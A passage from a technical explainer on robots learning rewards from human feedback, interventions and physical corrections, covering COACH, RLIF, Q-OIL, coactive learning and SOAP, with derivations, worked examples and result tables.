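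MacGlashan and colleagues also taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The teacher was one of the researchers and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

The researchers could reproduce the forgetting. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward. Suppose the predicted evaluation was 5 for staying and 4 for moving. A single reward of 1 is below 5, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, and once that drops below 4, the robot moves. In Convergent Actor-Critic COACH, by contrast, any praise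 makes the action more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks. The agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft directly from the screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. It stored each stretch of play that ended in feedback and trained on it repeatedly to learn more from each signal.

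Shah and colleagues showed that the method, although called "convergent", can settle on a suboptimal policy if the teacher gives the task's immediate rewards, or a simple right-or-wrong signal, instead of advantages. This happens because the updates ignore the discount factor, so the learner behaves as if later rewards counted in full. In one of their examples, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but the learner compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

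Their repaired version, Episodic COACH or E-COACH, resets the trace e to zero at the start of each episode. At step t of the episode, it makes two updates:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

The factor γᵗ restores the discounting, and the trace no longer fades. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but improvement is still possible). They also cite evidence that people don't typically give immediate rewards as feedback, so part of the fix addresses a case that may be rare.

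Like COACH, neither version leaves a reward function behind for retraining.

### Learning from the moment of intervention

Interventions can also be a source of reward, but most methods that use them copy the teacher's actions. The simplest form of copying, behavioural cloning, trains a policy on demonstrations. It tends to fail when a small error leads the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more errors. The total number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

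DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the learner, asks an expert what they would have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The total error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. Labelling states one by one is awkward while a robot is moving, so the variant HG-DAgger lets a person take over the controls when necessary.

Both methods assume that the expert acts almost optimally. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the braking would be a poor lesson for the car, which should have avoided the situation in the first place. The car can learn more from the fact that the driver had to step in.

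Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF) gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to everything else. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the data, including the teacher's own actions, to make interventions as rare as possible. The teacher's corrections can be clumsy, since the reward doesn't depend on how good they are.

The timing does have to be informative. RLIF's main model of the teacher assumes that they intervene with a high probability, such as 0.95, whenever

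Q_ref(s, teacher's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ

and with a low probability, such as 0.05, otherwise. Q_ref is the teacher's sense of how good an action is, and δ is how much worse than their own action they will tolerate. This sense of quality can be much better than the teacher's skill at the controls. The theory also assumes that the teacher would not interrupt their own way of doing the task.

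Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues bound how far each method can fall short of the best possible value V*:

RLIF's shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_teacher) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger's shortfall ≤ (V* − V_teacher) + δε/(1 − γ)

V_teacher is the value of the teacher's own performance, and V_ref is the value of the policy that matches their judgement. If the best possible value is 100, V_ref is 95 and V_teacher is 60, then the first term is 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger.

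The remaining term depends on ε, the rate at which the learned policy disagrees with the teacher. DAgger's ε counts only disagreement with the teacher's actions, while RLIF's is the larger of that rate and the rate of disagreement with the teacher's judgement. This term can therefore be larger for RLIF, although Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Their comparison is also between worst-case limits, not actual performance.

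The experiments used simulated teachers of different skill. A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
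| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with weak teachers, which is consistent with the theory. The only imitation method to beat it in any setting was a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions, which scored 113 on walking with the strongest teacher. Randomly timed interventions usually lowered RLIF's scores, sometimes by a lot. RLIF still scored 75 on hopping with random interventions from a weak teacher. Random penalties contain no information about the task, so some of RLIF's performance presumably comes from the other data it trains on.

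With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### What a penalty for interruptions rewards

The ideal policy under RLIF's reward is one that the teacher never interrupts. Such a policy is sure to do the task well only if the teacher steps in for the right reasons. In a cart-pole task, if the teacher intervenes when the pole is about to fall but ignores where the cart goes, the learner has no incentive to keep the cart near the middle of the track. Similarly, a robot that stands still earns the maximum reward if the teacher never intervenes to make it move.

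A distracted teacher causes more trouble in RLIF than in TAMER or COACH, which ignore silence. RLIF gives silence a reward of 0, the highest available, so inattention counts as approval. Luo and colleagues found that performance fell when they made the simulated teacher's judgement less accurate. Other methods use an explicit model of the person to infer their values from when they intervene, instead of using the interventions themselves as the reward.

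The penalties come from one teacher interrupting one robot, so if the robot's joints lock, someone has to watch and interrupt it again to retrain it.

### When people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual assumptions with real behaviour. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 runs totalling about 200,000 time steps. The researchers trained near-optimal policies for the same tasks and used them to estimate the value of every state and action.

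The robot's actions just before an intervention were hardly worse than its actions at other times, but people tended to step in after the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen for a while. This conflicts with RLIF's theory, which assumes that interventions depend only on the current action. RLIF can still learn something from a late penalty, because reinforcement learning assigns some of the penalty to earlier actions, but the signal is less precise than the theory assumes.

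A model based on progress predicted interventions better than one based on the current action, though neither did well. It caught 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45%, and only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 11%. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

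The corrections were mediocre. The average action during an intervention implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from success than before. People sometimes had in mind a different strategy from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side.

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. It adds a small bonus b to the task's ordinary reward for each step the teacher controls. RLIF, by contrast, penalizes the step before the teacher intervenes.

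On its own, this bonus would teach the robot to get stuck. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, so the failure that brought the teacher in would start to look attractive. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, learns the target

task reward + b + γ × (the first critic's value for the next step)

Because the value of the next step comes from the first critic, the bonus doesn't spread from the corrected step to the mistakes before it. Training also mildly pushes the policy to imitate the corrections. As the robot improves and the teacher intervenes less, bonuses become rarer and the task reward dominates. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single critic instead, performance got worse as they raised the bonus.

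Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF failed to learn in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. On three tasks with a real robot arm, supervised by one person, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The comparison was with reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections, without the bonus:

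| Two-armed task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% with Q-OIL, 25.2% without |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker | 70% | 30% | 10.7% with Q-OIL, 23.8% without |

The pouring results come from only ten trials per method, compared with 30 for the backpack results, so a difference of four successes in pouring is weak evidence.

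Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL also starts with a reward for completing the task. For placing a pen in a bowl, a classifier provided this reward when it detected the pen inside. The teacher's interventions helped the robot reach that goal sooner, but someone had to specify the goal before the teaching began.

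## Learning a reward when the robot can plan its motion

Some robots plan a whole trajectory before they move. If a person changes part of the plan, the learner can compare the two trajectories and look for a reward that scores the person's version higher. This reward describes the motion, so the robot can use it to plan again when the objects around it have moved.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims developed the basic method for web search and film recommendations in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a search query, and presents an option y, such as a ranked list of pages. The person responds with an option ȳ that they like better, though it need not be the best one, y*. For example, someone who skips result A and clicks on B and D implies that a list starting with B and D would have been better,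 although an even better list probably exists.

The person's utility is a linear reward, U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), with weights w* that the system doesn't know. The preference perceptron starts with all its own weights w at 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Present the option y with the highest score w·φ(x, y).
2. Receive the person's improved option ȳ.
3. Update the weights: w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

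If the improved option has more of some feature, the weight of that feature rises by the difference. If the person changes nothing, the weights stay as they are. The standard perceptron, an algorithm for sorting examples into categories, has a similar update but needs the correct answer every time.

The theory does require improvements of a certain size. Feedback is α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α·(U(x, y*) − U(x, y)) − ξ

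where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the slack ξ measures how far a particular correction falls short. With α = 0.2 and no slack, a person looking at an option 10 points below the best must improve it by at least 2 points. Once the system is only 1 point below the best, an improvement of 0.2 is enough. The algorithm doesn't need to know α or ξ.

Regret is how far the presented option falls below the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after T rounds

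average regret ≤ (1/(αT))·Σξ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of a feature vector. The proof is short. The system always presents the option with the highest score under its current weights, so the correction can't score higher under those weights. The update therefore never points in the same direction as w, and the squared length of w grows by at most 4R² per round, which keeps the length of w below 2R√T. The product w*·w, meanwhile, equals the sum of all the true improvements people have made. A product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. Every bad option must bring a sizeable improvement, so the system can't keep presenting bad options without breaking this limit.

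With R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1, α = 0.1 and no slack, the bound is 0.2 after 10,000 rounds. The worst possible regret is 2, so the bound is uninformative for the first 100 rounds, when it is at least 2. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if every correction is perfect, but real problems can be much easier than the worst case.

Slack matters if people stop correcting when the result is good enough. When the person leaves an option alone, ξ must equal α times the remaining shortfall, so the bound allows exactly the shortfall the person tolerated. The bound applies to the options presented, not the weights. If no laptop is ever in the robot's way, its weight for laptops can stay at 0 without causing regret, even though the robot has learned nothing about them.

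To check whether ordinary behaviour contains real improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, then compared the new list with the original using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the rest involved no change. The clicks were also informative when experimenters had reversed Google's top ten results. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) describes the person as picking the best of the alternatives they consider, which is close to the choice model that Jeon and colleagues use.

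### Teaching preferences to robot arms

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the preference perceptron to two robots with seven-joint arms. Baxter moved items at a grocery checkout, and PR2 did household tasks. An ordinary planner finds a path that avoids collisions, but a robot following that path may swing a knife close to a customer or carry water over a laptop.

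The features include the arm's posture, how much the carried object tilts and shakes, and the object's distance from nearby surfaces. Other features combine the properties of two objects. For example, if one weight covers liquids near electronics, a correction made with a glass of water and a laptop can also apply to a bowl of soup and a phone.

People could correct the robot by picking a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touchscreen, guiding Baxter's arm to move one point of the path, or dragging a point in a simulator. The robot can't check every possible path, so a planner sampled a varied set and the robot chose the one with the highest score.

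Experts rated thousands of trajectories from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top choice as a fraction of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback on new tasks:

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free planning only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Corrections treated as optimal demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.54 |
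| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third row is an online version of Maximum Margin Planning, an IRL method that looks for a reward under which the expert's trajectory scores higher than all others by a margin. When the method treats each slightly improved path as the best possible one, it accumulates examples that contradict each other. The comparison doesn't show how well IRL would do with good demonstrations, because the method never received any.

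Five students then trained Baxter on ten tasks each. On average, they needed about three choices from the list and two physical corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes. They rated the resulting trajectories 3.8 out of 5. They used physical corrections more on the harder tasks, which required fixing a particular point precisely. Two others trained PR2, too few to say much about differences between people.

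People who edit a language model's draft also produce an improved version that may be far from ideal. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treated each edited text as preferable to the draft, and their models learned faster on three tasks than with conventional comparisons between two machine-written texts. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared this preference training with imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the edited text. A second language model played the user, and the score was the amount of editing that new drafts still needed, relative to their length. For summaries, imitation cut the score from 0.95 to 0.54 when the training edits had fixed everything the user disliked, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 when they had fixed some of it.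 Preference training scored 1.08 with full edits, which was worse than no training, and 0.83 with partial edits. Combining both objectives gave 0.21 with full edits and 0.36 with partial ones. For emails, preference training alone scored 0.34 with either kind of edit, and adding imitation didn't help.

### From a push to a preferred trajectory

In Jain and colleagues' work, users corrected a proposed trajectory before the robot settled on it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to learn from a push during a task and change how it did the rest of that task. Many robots that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring when someone pushes it. Once the person lets go, the arm returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing.

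Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fuller account of the method. The reward at each moment is

r = w·φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

where x is the robot's position and velocity, u_R is the force the robot applies at its joints and u_H is the force from the person. The second term penalizes human effort, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Without it, a robot could do well by leaving the work to the person.

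The person knows the weights w and the robot does not. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. Here the full state is the pair (x, w), and each push is an observation that carries information about w. The robot assumes that people choose pushes in the noisy but sensible way described earlier:

P(u_H | x, u_R; w) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; w))

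Q is the expected return if the robot behaves optimally from the next step onwards. An exact solution would require computing Q for every possible set of weights w, many times a second, so Losey and colleagues simplify the problem. The robot plans as if it will know w at the next step, so it never acts just to learn more about the weights. It keeps a single best estimate of w instead of a probability for each possibility. It also reasons about whole trajectories, so it must first work out which trajectory a push was meant to produce.

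For this, the robot spreads the push along its planned trajectory ξ_R:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H contains the person's force at the current time step and zeros at all others. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, and μ sets the size of the change. The path bends smoothly, and both ends stay in place.

The next assumption is that the person wants a trajectory with a high reward that isn't too far from the current plan. If Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory, then

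P(ξ_H | ξ_R; w) = exp(w·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(w·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

The integral in the denominator runs over every trajectory the person could have intended, which is too many to compute. Laplace's method replaces it with the area under a bell curve centred on the peak. The robot takes its own plan ξ_R as the peak, because it planned that trajectory to have the highest reward. The distance term is zero there, so the height of the peak is exp(w·Φ(ξ_R)). Treating the width of the curve as constant leaves

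P(ξ_H | ξ_R; w) ≈ exp(w·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

This works best for weights near the current estimate, since the robot's plan would not be the peak under very different weights.

The formula can't determine the weights by itself. Making w longer in the direction of the feature change always raises the probability, so there is no best value. A prior solves this by penalizing distance from the initial weights w₀. After several corrections, the robot looks for the w that maximizes

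w·Σ(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2η)

Setting the gradient to zero gives w = w₀ + η·Σ(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), or, for one correction at a time,

w ← w + η·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size η. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on w. A harder push still has a larger effect, since it bends the path further and changes the features more.

### A cup carried too high

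Suppose a robot carries a cup between two stands, both 40 cm above a table. The reward penalizes changes in height, with a fixed weight of 1, and total height, with an unknown weight w. Measuring heights h in units of 10 cm, the reward of a path with five points is

R = −Σ(change in h)² − w·Σh

The robot starts with w = 0 and plans a level path. The person pushes the cup down 20 cm at the midpoint, and the deformation step lowers the neighbouring points by half as much.

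| Path | Start | Point 2 | Midpoint | Point 4 | End | Total (units of 10 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 20 |
| Path implied by the push | 40 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 40 cm | 16 |
| New plan | 40 cm | 32.5 cm | 30 cm | 32.5 cm | 40 cm | 17.5 |

The push reduces the total height by 4. With η = 0.25, the weight w rises from 0 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the robot plans the best path for that weight. Under the new reward, the original path and the pushed path both score −20, while the new plan scores −18.75. One push therefore brings the cup only halfway to where the person put it. A second push of the same strength would raise w to 2, and the next plan would pass the midpoint at 20 cm.

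The robot can now use w for other paths. If it later carries the cup over a second table, it will keep the cup low there too. Copying the bend would change only the path the person pushed.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Losey and colleagues first simulated a point moving in a plane. In one task, they compared the simple update with a fuller calculation that tracked the probability of two candidate weights. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, the normalized regret was 0.62 for the simple update and 0.55 for the fuller calculation. Both beat impedance control, but both assumed that the robot would know the weights at the next step, so the test doesn't measure how much that assumption worsens performance.

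In another simulation, the person wanted the robot to carry coffee around a laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop without help. A robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

Ten people with technical backgrounds then worked with a real seven-joint arm. None had used the robot before. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each with a different mistake: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or passed over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control, and half started with each method. The experimenters chose the correct objective and showed participants the desired trajectory, because they couldn't observe participants' own preferences.

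With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's motion was closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In a survey with a seven-point scale, where higher scores were better, the average ratings were:

| Question | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot understand what I wanted? | 1.70 | 5.10 |
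| Did it need little correction? | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Was it predictable? | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Did it work with me? | 1.80 | 4.80 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant wrote that after a hard push, the robot sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

The learning problem was easy, since each task had two features and only one unknown weight. The comparison method couldn't learn, so the study is good evidence that learning from pushes helps but weak evidence for this particular model of pushes. With more features, a push meant to lower the cup may also tilt it, so Losey and colleagues developed a variant that updates one feature at a time. The study measured performance during the task that people were correcting, and Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks.

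### Reading several corrections together

The update treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when two robot arms carry a bag of groceries. The person wants the bag in a different place but can only push one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't care about the bag.

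If the robot waits until the person has finished and learns only from the final trajectory, it avoids some of this confusion, but it can't use the corrections during the task. The final trajectory may also be poor, because one arm may have been in the wrong place for part of the motion while the person was fixing the other.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. Each push bends the trajectory left by the previous one, giving trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_K. For K pushes u₁ to u_K, the accumulated evidence for weights w is

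D(w) = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ·R(ξₜ; w) − γ·Σ‖uₜ‖²

Here α gives less influence to earlier trajectories and γ sets the cost of effort. The probability of the sequence is then approximately

P(sequence | w) ≈ exp(D(w) − D*(w))

where D*(w) is the highest value the person could have achieved with K pushes if w were their true weights. Suppose the pushes score 8 out of a possible 9 under a reward that protects the bag, and 10 out of a possible 14 under one that only cares about where the bag ends up. The raw score favours the second reward. But someone who only cared about the destination could have done much better, so the probabilities are proportional to e⁻¹ and e⁻⁴. If both rewards were equally likely at first, the one that protects the bag now has a probability of about 95%.

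Calculating D*(w) is slow because it requires searching over both when and how to push. The robot calculates it before the task for a set of candidate weights and stores the results.

Nine people each corrected the two real arms in five episodes. The robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates:

| How the robot read the corrections | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
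| Final trajectory only | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections separately was no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. In an online simulation with 15 participants, learning from only the final trajectory worked about as well as learning from the full sequence when there was one robot, and much worse when there were two. The extra calculation therefore seems most useful when people can't fix everything at once. Choosing among three prepared rewards is much easier than finding unknown weights.

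### When the best trajectory is out of reach

These methods require the robot to compute the best trajectory for its current weights. The preference perceptron's proof depends on this because the presented option must score at least as high as the correction under those weights. Losey and colleagues need it to replan after a push and to remove the integral from their formula. Their robot could do it because it had a model of how the arm moves and could calculate a path's features in advance.

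An approximate search can be enough. Jain and colleagues also tested a version in which the user picked the best of five random trajectories, and the robot still learned, but more slowly. Tucker and colleagues can't search all possible texts, so they sample several drafts and present the one with the highest score. They point out that the regret guarantee still holds if the draft scores higher than the person's edit under the current model. If the edit already scores higher, the model ranks the two texts as the person does, so the edit gives no reason to update it. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) covers problems so hard that the system can only find solutions that no small change would improve, and experts only make small changes. It bounds the average effort experts spend on corrections.

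The cart and pole from the COACH experiments are harder to fit into this framework. COACH doesn't use a model of the cart's dynamics, so the learner can't calculate the best trajectory for a new set of weights. It would have to run reinforcement learning after every update, which could take many episodes. During teaching, the cart also follows a policy that the teacher has adjusted directly, which needn't be optimal for any reward the learner is considering. SOAP therefore uses the episodes the cart has already run.

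## Computing a reward from the record of a teaching session

SOAP compares each episode of a COACH session with the one before it and searches for weights that give the better of the two a higher return. Celemin and Kober designed it for tasks with unknown dynamics, so it can't compare a plan with a corrected version of that plan. The session also leaves no record of what the cart would have done without help, because each correction changes the policy while the episode is still running.

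### The procedure

A COACH policy usually improves as the session goes on, so one could simply assume that every episode beats the last. Celemin and Kober relax this assumption by asking the teacher:

1. Set the reward weights w to 0 and run one COACH episode, ζ₀.
2. Run another COACH episode, ζⱼ, with the teacher correcting the policy as usual.
3. Ask the teacher whether the new episode was better (pⱼ = +1) or worse (pⱼ = −1) than the previous one.
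4. Update the weights: w ← w + α·pⱼ·(Φ(ζⱼ) − Φ(ζⱼ₋₁)).
5. Stop if the teacher is happy with the policy. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Φ(ζ) holds the features of a whole episode, and α sets the size of the update. The policy changes during each episode, but the reward weights change only between episodes. The weights have no effect on the teaching, but reinforcement learning uses them later.

SOAP collects both advice from the teacher during the episodes and evaluative feedback, the judgement p, after each one.

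### Deriving the update

Celemin and Kober start from the model that Bajcsy and colleagues used for pushes, which compares the robot's plan with the trajectory that a push implies. They put the previous episode in place of the plan and the new episode in place of the pushed trajectory:

P(ζⱼ | ζⱼ₋₁; w) ≈ exp(pⱼ·w·(Φ(ζⱼ) − Φ(ζⱼ₋₁)) − λ‖ζⱼ − ζⱼ₋₁‖²)

The product w·(Φ(ζⱼ) − Φ(ζⱼ₋₁)) is the difference in return between the two episodes. If the teacher says "better", the observation is more probable under weights that give the new episode a higher return. If the teacher says "worse", p reverses the sign. The last term makes large changes between episodes less probable.

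As in the method for pushes, a Gaussian prior penalizes distance from the starting weights w₀:

P(w) ∝ exp(−‖w − w₀‖²/(2α))

Here α is the variance, so a larger α lets the weights move further from where they started.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights after the session is proportional to the prior times the probability of every comparison, assuming that the comparisons are independent. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

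log P(w | session) = Σ pᵢ·w·(Φ(ζᵢ) − Φ(ζᵢ₋₁)) − λΣ‖ζᵢ − ζᵢ₋₁‖² − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2α) + constant

The λ term again drops out because it does not contain w. At the maximum, the gradient with respect to w is zero:

Σ pᵢ(Φ(ζᵢ) − Φ(ζᵢ₋₁)) − (w − w₀)/α = 0

Solving for w gives

w = w₀ + α·Σ pᵢ(Φ(ζᵢ) − Φ(ζᵢ₋₁))

Adding the terms of this sum one at a time gives the update in step 4.

If the starting weights are 0, the choice of α hardly matters, because it only rescales the reward.

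### An example with four episodes

Suppose a reward has two features, α is 0.1, and the weights start at 0. The teacher judges the second episode better than the first, the third worse than the second, and the fourth better than the third.

| Episode | Features | Judgement | p × change in features | Weights afterwards | Return under the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | none | none | (0, 0) | 10.8 |
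| 2 | (14, 3) | better | (4, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 15.0 |
| 3 | (13, 6) | worse | (1, −3) | (0.5, −0.2) | 12.0 |
| 4 | (20, 2) | better | (7, −4) | (1.2, −0.6) | 22.8 |

In the third episode, the first feature fell by 1 and the second rose by 3. Because the teacher called this worse, SOAP reverses the sign of both changes, which makes the second weight negative. The final weights agree with all three judgements, although the formula does not guarantee this.

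### The advice itself drops out

The advice signals h do not appear in this formula, an omission Celemin and Kober do not discuss. Thirty presses of "less" in one state affect the reward only through the motion they produce. If two teachers pressed different keys but produced the same episodes and gave the same verdicts, SOAP would compute the same reward for both.

Although SOAP gets a reward from a session of corrections, it learns from comparisons between episodes rather than from the corrections themselves. The corrections help by taking the learner from failure to success in a few dozen episodes, which gives SOAP both bad and good behaviour to compare.

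Independent evidence indicates that a record of improvement is informative even without corrections. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which learns a reward from trajectories ranked from worst to best. They report that T-REX could also learn good policies just by observing a novice improve unevenly over time.

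### Most episodes can cancel out

If the teacher judges every episode better than the last, the features of each middle episode appear once with a plus and once with a minus. For four episodes,

(Φ(ζ₁) − Φ(ζ₀)) + (Φ(ζ₂) − Φ(ζ₁)) + (Φ(ζ₃) − Φ(ζ₂)) = Φ(ζ₃) − Φ(ζ₀)

With the features from the example, the weights would be 0.1 × ((20, 2) − (10, 2)) = (1.0, 0). The second feature has a weight of 0 because it ended where it began, even though it rose to 6 in between. A session of 100 steady improvements would give the same reward as its first and last episodes alone.

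With mixed verdicts, a middle episode counts only if the verdict changes straight after it. In the original example, the second episode was a peak, better than both its neighbours, so its features count twice. The third was a trough, and its features count twice with a minus sign:

−(10, 2) + 2·(14, 3) − 2·(13, 6) + (20, 2) = (12, −6)

Multiplying by 0.1 gives (1.2, −0.6), as before. Apart from the start and end of the session, SOAP learns only from setbacks and recoveries, so a session without setbacks is the least informative.

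The reward that Celemin and Kober obtained for their camera-tracking robot arm fits this analysis. It was highest when the object was in the centre of the image, and it had three shallow valleys further out. The object paused three times in each episode, and the earliest policies were too slow to centre it, so it spent a lot of time where the valleys are. The formula subtracts the features of the first episode, which would produce such valleys. Places that no episode visited keep their starting weight of 0, which is higher than the valleys.

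That reward came from two runs of SOAP, of 17 and 23 episodes. The second run started from the weights of the first. Celemin and Kober do not report how often the teacher answered "worse". If the teacher always answered "better", only four of the 40 episodes influenced the reward.

### Episodes of different lengths

Celemin and Kober do not specify whether Φ(ζ) sums the features over an episode or averages them. Bajcsy and colleagues, whose model they adapted, use sums. The choice matters for the cart, whose episodes can last from a few steps to 5,000, but not for the robot arm, because all its episodes lasted 600 steps.

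Suppose tilt is the only feature. In the first episode, the pole tilts by 4 units on average and falls after 50 steps. In the last episode, it tilts by 0.5 units on average and stays up for 2,000 steps. The teacher judges each episode to be better than the one before.

| How SOAP measures tilt | First episode | Last episode | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 1,000 | Positive |
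| Average | 4 | 0.5 | Negative |

If SOAP uses the total tilt in each episode, it rewards tilting, because a long, good episode accumulates more tilt than a short, bad one. If it uses the average tilt, it correctly penalizes tilting, but reinforcement learning then adds up the penalties over the episode. At a weight of −1, the first episode scores −200 and the last scores −1,000, so the learner does best by dropping the pole quickly.

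The same problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how always-positive rewards encourage a learner to prolong the episode and always-negative rewards encourage it to finish early.

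Totals can sometimes help. If one of the features always equals 1, its total is the number of steps, and SOAP gives it a positive weight when longer episodes are better. The result is a fixed reward for every step, which is the cart's engineered reward. With averages, this feature is 1 for every episode, so its weight stays at 0. But with totals, any other feature that is never negative, such as tilt, can also gain weight just because the episodes got longer.

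*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes a remedy for adversarial imitation learning that adds a feature marking the state after an episode has ended and learns a reward for that state too. For SOAP, this could mean extending every cart episode to 5,000 steps and counting the steps after the fall. In the example, that count drops from 4,950 to 3,000, so falling gets a negative weight. But the total tilt would still rise from 200 to 1,000 unless the designer also assigned a large tilt to a fallen pole.

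### Features that change together

The choice of features is probably SOAP's most important assumption, because later calculations can't make up for a missing feature. For the robot arm, Celemin and Kober used features of the object's position in the image and left out its velocity, so that the learned reward would have the same information as the engineered one. This was reasonable for a comparison, but it also gave SOAP prior information about which variables matter.

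Even with the right features on the list, a feature's weight reflects how much the feature changed during the session, not how much the teacher cared about it. As someone learns to teach pole balancing, the pole's tilt and the cart's speed and distance from the centre may all shrink. SOAP would then penalize all three, even if the teacher cared only about tilt.

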